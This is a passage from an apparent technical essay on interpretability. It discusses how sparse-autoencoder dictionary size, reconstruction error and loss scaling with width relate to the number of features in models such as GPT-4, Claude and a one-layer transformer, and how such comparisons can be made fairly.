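The relation between concept frequency and dictionary size is mostly a reason for caution in comparisons with small models. If it also held for the one-layer transformer, a dictionary with 3,636 live latents would usually have separate latents only for concepts that occur more than about once in 4,000 tokens. Arabic script, at one token in 770, is common enough. If the dictionary had no latent for a rare chemical element, that would not be evidence about whether the small model represents the element, even if Claude's dictionary had a latent for it.

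### Scaling laws for dictionaries

Gao and colleagues fitted an equation to the reconstruction error of dictionaries for GPT-4. The error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for always guessing the average activation vector. For n latents, of which k are active on each token, it is:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. With 32 active latents, it falls as n^−0.16, so doubling the dictionary reduces it by about 11%. The second term doesn't contain n, so a larger dictionary can't reduce it. The equation gives these errors:

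| Latents | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

A dictionary with 131,072 latents and 128 active at once has less reconstruction error than one with a million latents and 32 active. The number of latents needed for a given error therefore depends heavily on how many can be active at once, and two dictionaries with equally good reconstructions can differ in size by a factor of eight or more.

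The rate of improvement doesn't measure how many features a model has either. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the error for text-embedding models falls as n^−0.12 to n^−0.18, and falls faster when more latents are active. The first term for GPT-4 falls at similar rates, although the networks are very different.

Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, all with the same architecture and training setup as GPT-4. With 32 latents active on each token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Because the method stayed the same, this is better evidence than any comparison between laboratories that larger models have more structure to describe. But a larger model could have more features in total or more features active on each token. Either would raise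 the error with only 32 active latents, so the result can't be converted into a ratio of feature counts.

### The part that dictionaries leave unexplained

Gao and colleagues had not expected the second term in their equation, because a large enough dictionary could in principle reproduce every activation vector. They suspect that activations mix more and less structured components, some of which may be close to random noise. To measure how the error scales on noise, they trained SAEs on random vectors with 768 dimensions. The error fell with dictionary size n as n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 for GPT-2 small. A dictionary ten times as large would therefore cut the error by 9% on noise and by 45% on real activations.

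The error that shrinks comes from structure that additional latents can describe, which may be missing features or finer divisions of features already found. The error that seems permanent could come from noise, from features that are active too often for a sparse dictionary, or from very rare features whose effect on the curve is too gradual to notice over the sizes tested.

Unexplained variance is a poor guide to the number of missing features. Suppose a model has ten million features that are each active once in a billion tokens. On average, one of them would be active every 100 tokens. If a typical token has 100 other active features, these ten million would account for only about one in 10,000 feature activations, so a dictionary could miss all of them and still reconstruct the model's activations almost perfectly.

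The Claude dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance. Templeton and colleagues have no estimate of the total number of features, but they think their count is quite likely orders of magnitude too low. They expect that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training the model did.

Measuring the effect on predictions doesn't make different models comparable either. By the loss-recovered measure, GPT-4's dictionary scored 98.2%, compared with 79% for the main dictionary of the one-layer transformer. That measure is especially lenient for a whole residual stream, so Gao and colleagues also calculated how much compute it would take to train a model as good as GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place. It was 10% of GPT-4's training compute, so the missing 1.8% matters a great deal.

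Gao and colleagues also found that later tokens in a passage were harder to reconstruct, and suggest that these tokens have more active features. They used passages of only 64 tokens, which they think may be too short to show a model's most interesting behaviour.

### Evidence from how loss falls with width

A language model's loss falls in a regular way as the model grows. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* examines whether superposition could explain the rate, using an approach that needs no dictionary. It uses a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model in which some features are more common than others, and controls the amount of superposition by changing how strongly training shrinks or enlarges the weights.

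With little superposition, a model of width d represents roughly the d most common features and leaves out the rest, so its loss depends on how often the omitted features occur. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−1.2, the loss falls as d^−0.2, and doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

With strong superposition, the model represents all the features, and the loss comes from interference between them. The loss depends on the squared overlaps between feature directions, which are typically about 1/d for a model of width d, so doubling the width halves the loss. In the toy model, this held for many frequency distributions, but the loss fell faster when the frequencies dropped more steeply than about i^−1.5, where i is a feature's rank by frequency.

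The paper looks at four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Excluding the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, the loss was proportional to width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, imply an exponent of −0.88. Both are close to the −1 expected under strong superposition.

This makes superposition a plausible explanation for the trend, but it is weak evidence about the features in a hidden layer:

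- The paper treats tokens as the features and examines only the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. With over 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, the directions in this matrix have to overlap, whatever the hidden layers represent.
- The larger models were also deeper. The paper has to assume that the loss from having too few layers falls at about the same rate as the loss from having too few dimensions.
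- An earlier theory also predicts that loss falls as 1/d, because many parts of a network do the same task with independent errors that average out. The paper argues that this applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need.

Even if the explanation is right, the number of features can't be inferred from the rate at which loss falls with width. For n directions in d dimensions, the largest squared overlap must be at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). With 1,000 dimensions, this minimum is 0.0009 for 10,000 features and 0.0010 for a million. Having a hundred times as many features barely raises the minimum interference, so the loss would fall with width in almost the same way.

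### Comparisons that are sound

Counts are easiest to compare within one model. The Claude dictionaries use the same layer, type of SAE and definition of a live latent, so the relation between concept frequency and the number of live latents is informative. But this relation describes how a dictionary grows, and some of the latents that a larger dictionary adds may be splits of latents in a smaller one.

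To compare models of different sizes, researchers could train the same type of SAE on each model at the same relative depth, using the same text, the same passage length and enough tokens for training to converge. They should try several dictionary sizes and numbers of active latents, since a single setting may suit one model better than another. They could then compare how many latents each model's SAE needs to reach a given error. The effective number of features is also useful for ranking models when these settings match.

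Interpretability tests should use the same cutoff for every model being compared. Liu and Deng found similar pass rates for two sizes of Gemma 2, but this is partly because they set the cutoffs separately for each model. Each model also needs its own control with random weights, because Heap and colleagues found that the gap between trained and random networks depended on model size.

Researchers could also compare the models fairly using a list of known concepts. For each concept, they could train a probe on each model to test whether the model represents it, then check whether the model's dictionary has a latent for it. This would separate concepts the smaller model lacks from those it represents but that are missing from its dictionary.

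Models can also be compared by the share of a dictionary's live latents that would have to be distinct features for features to outnumber dimensions. For the one-layer transformer, that share is about 14%. Claude's smallest dictionary has about a million live latents, so if the stream has 12,000 dimensions, the share is just over 1%. Templeton and colleagues found that a random sample of 100 latents was significantly more interpretable on average than neurons. The claim that features outnumber dimensions therefore has more room for error in Claude than in the small model, even though nobody knows how many more features Claude has.
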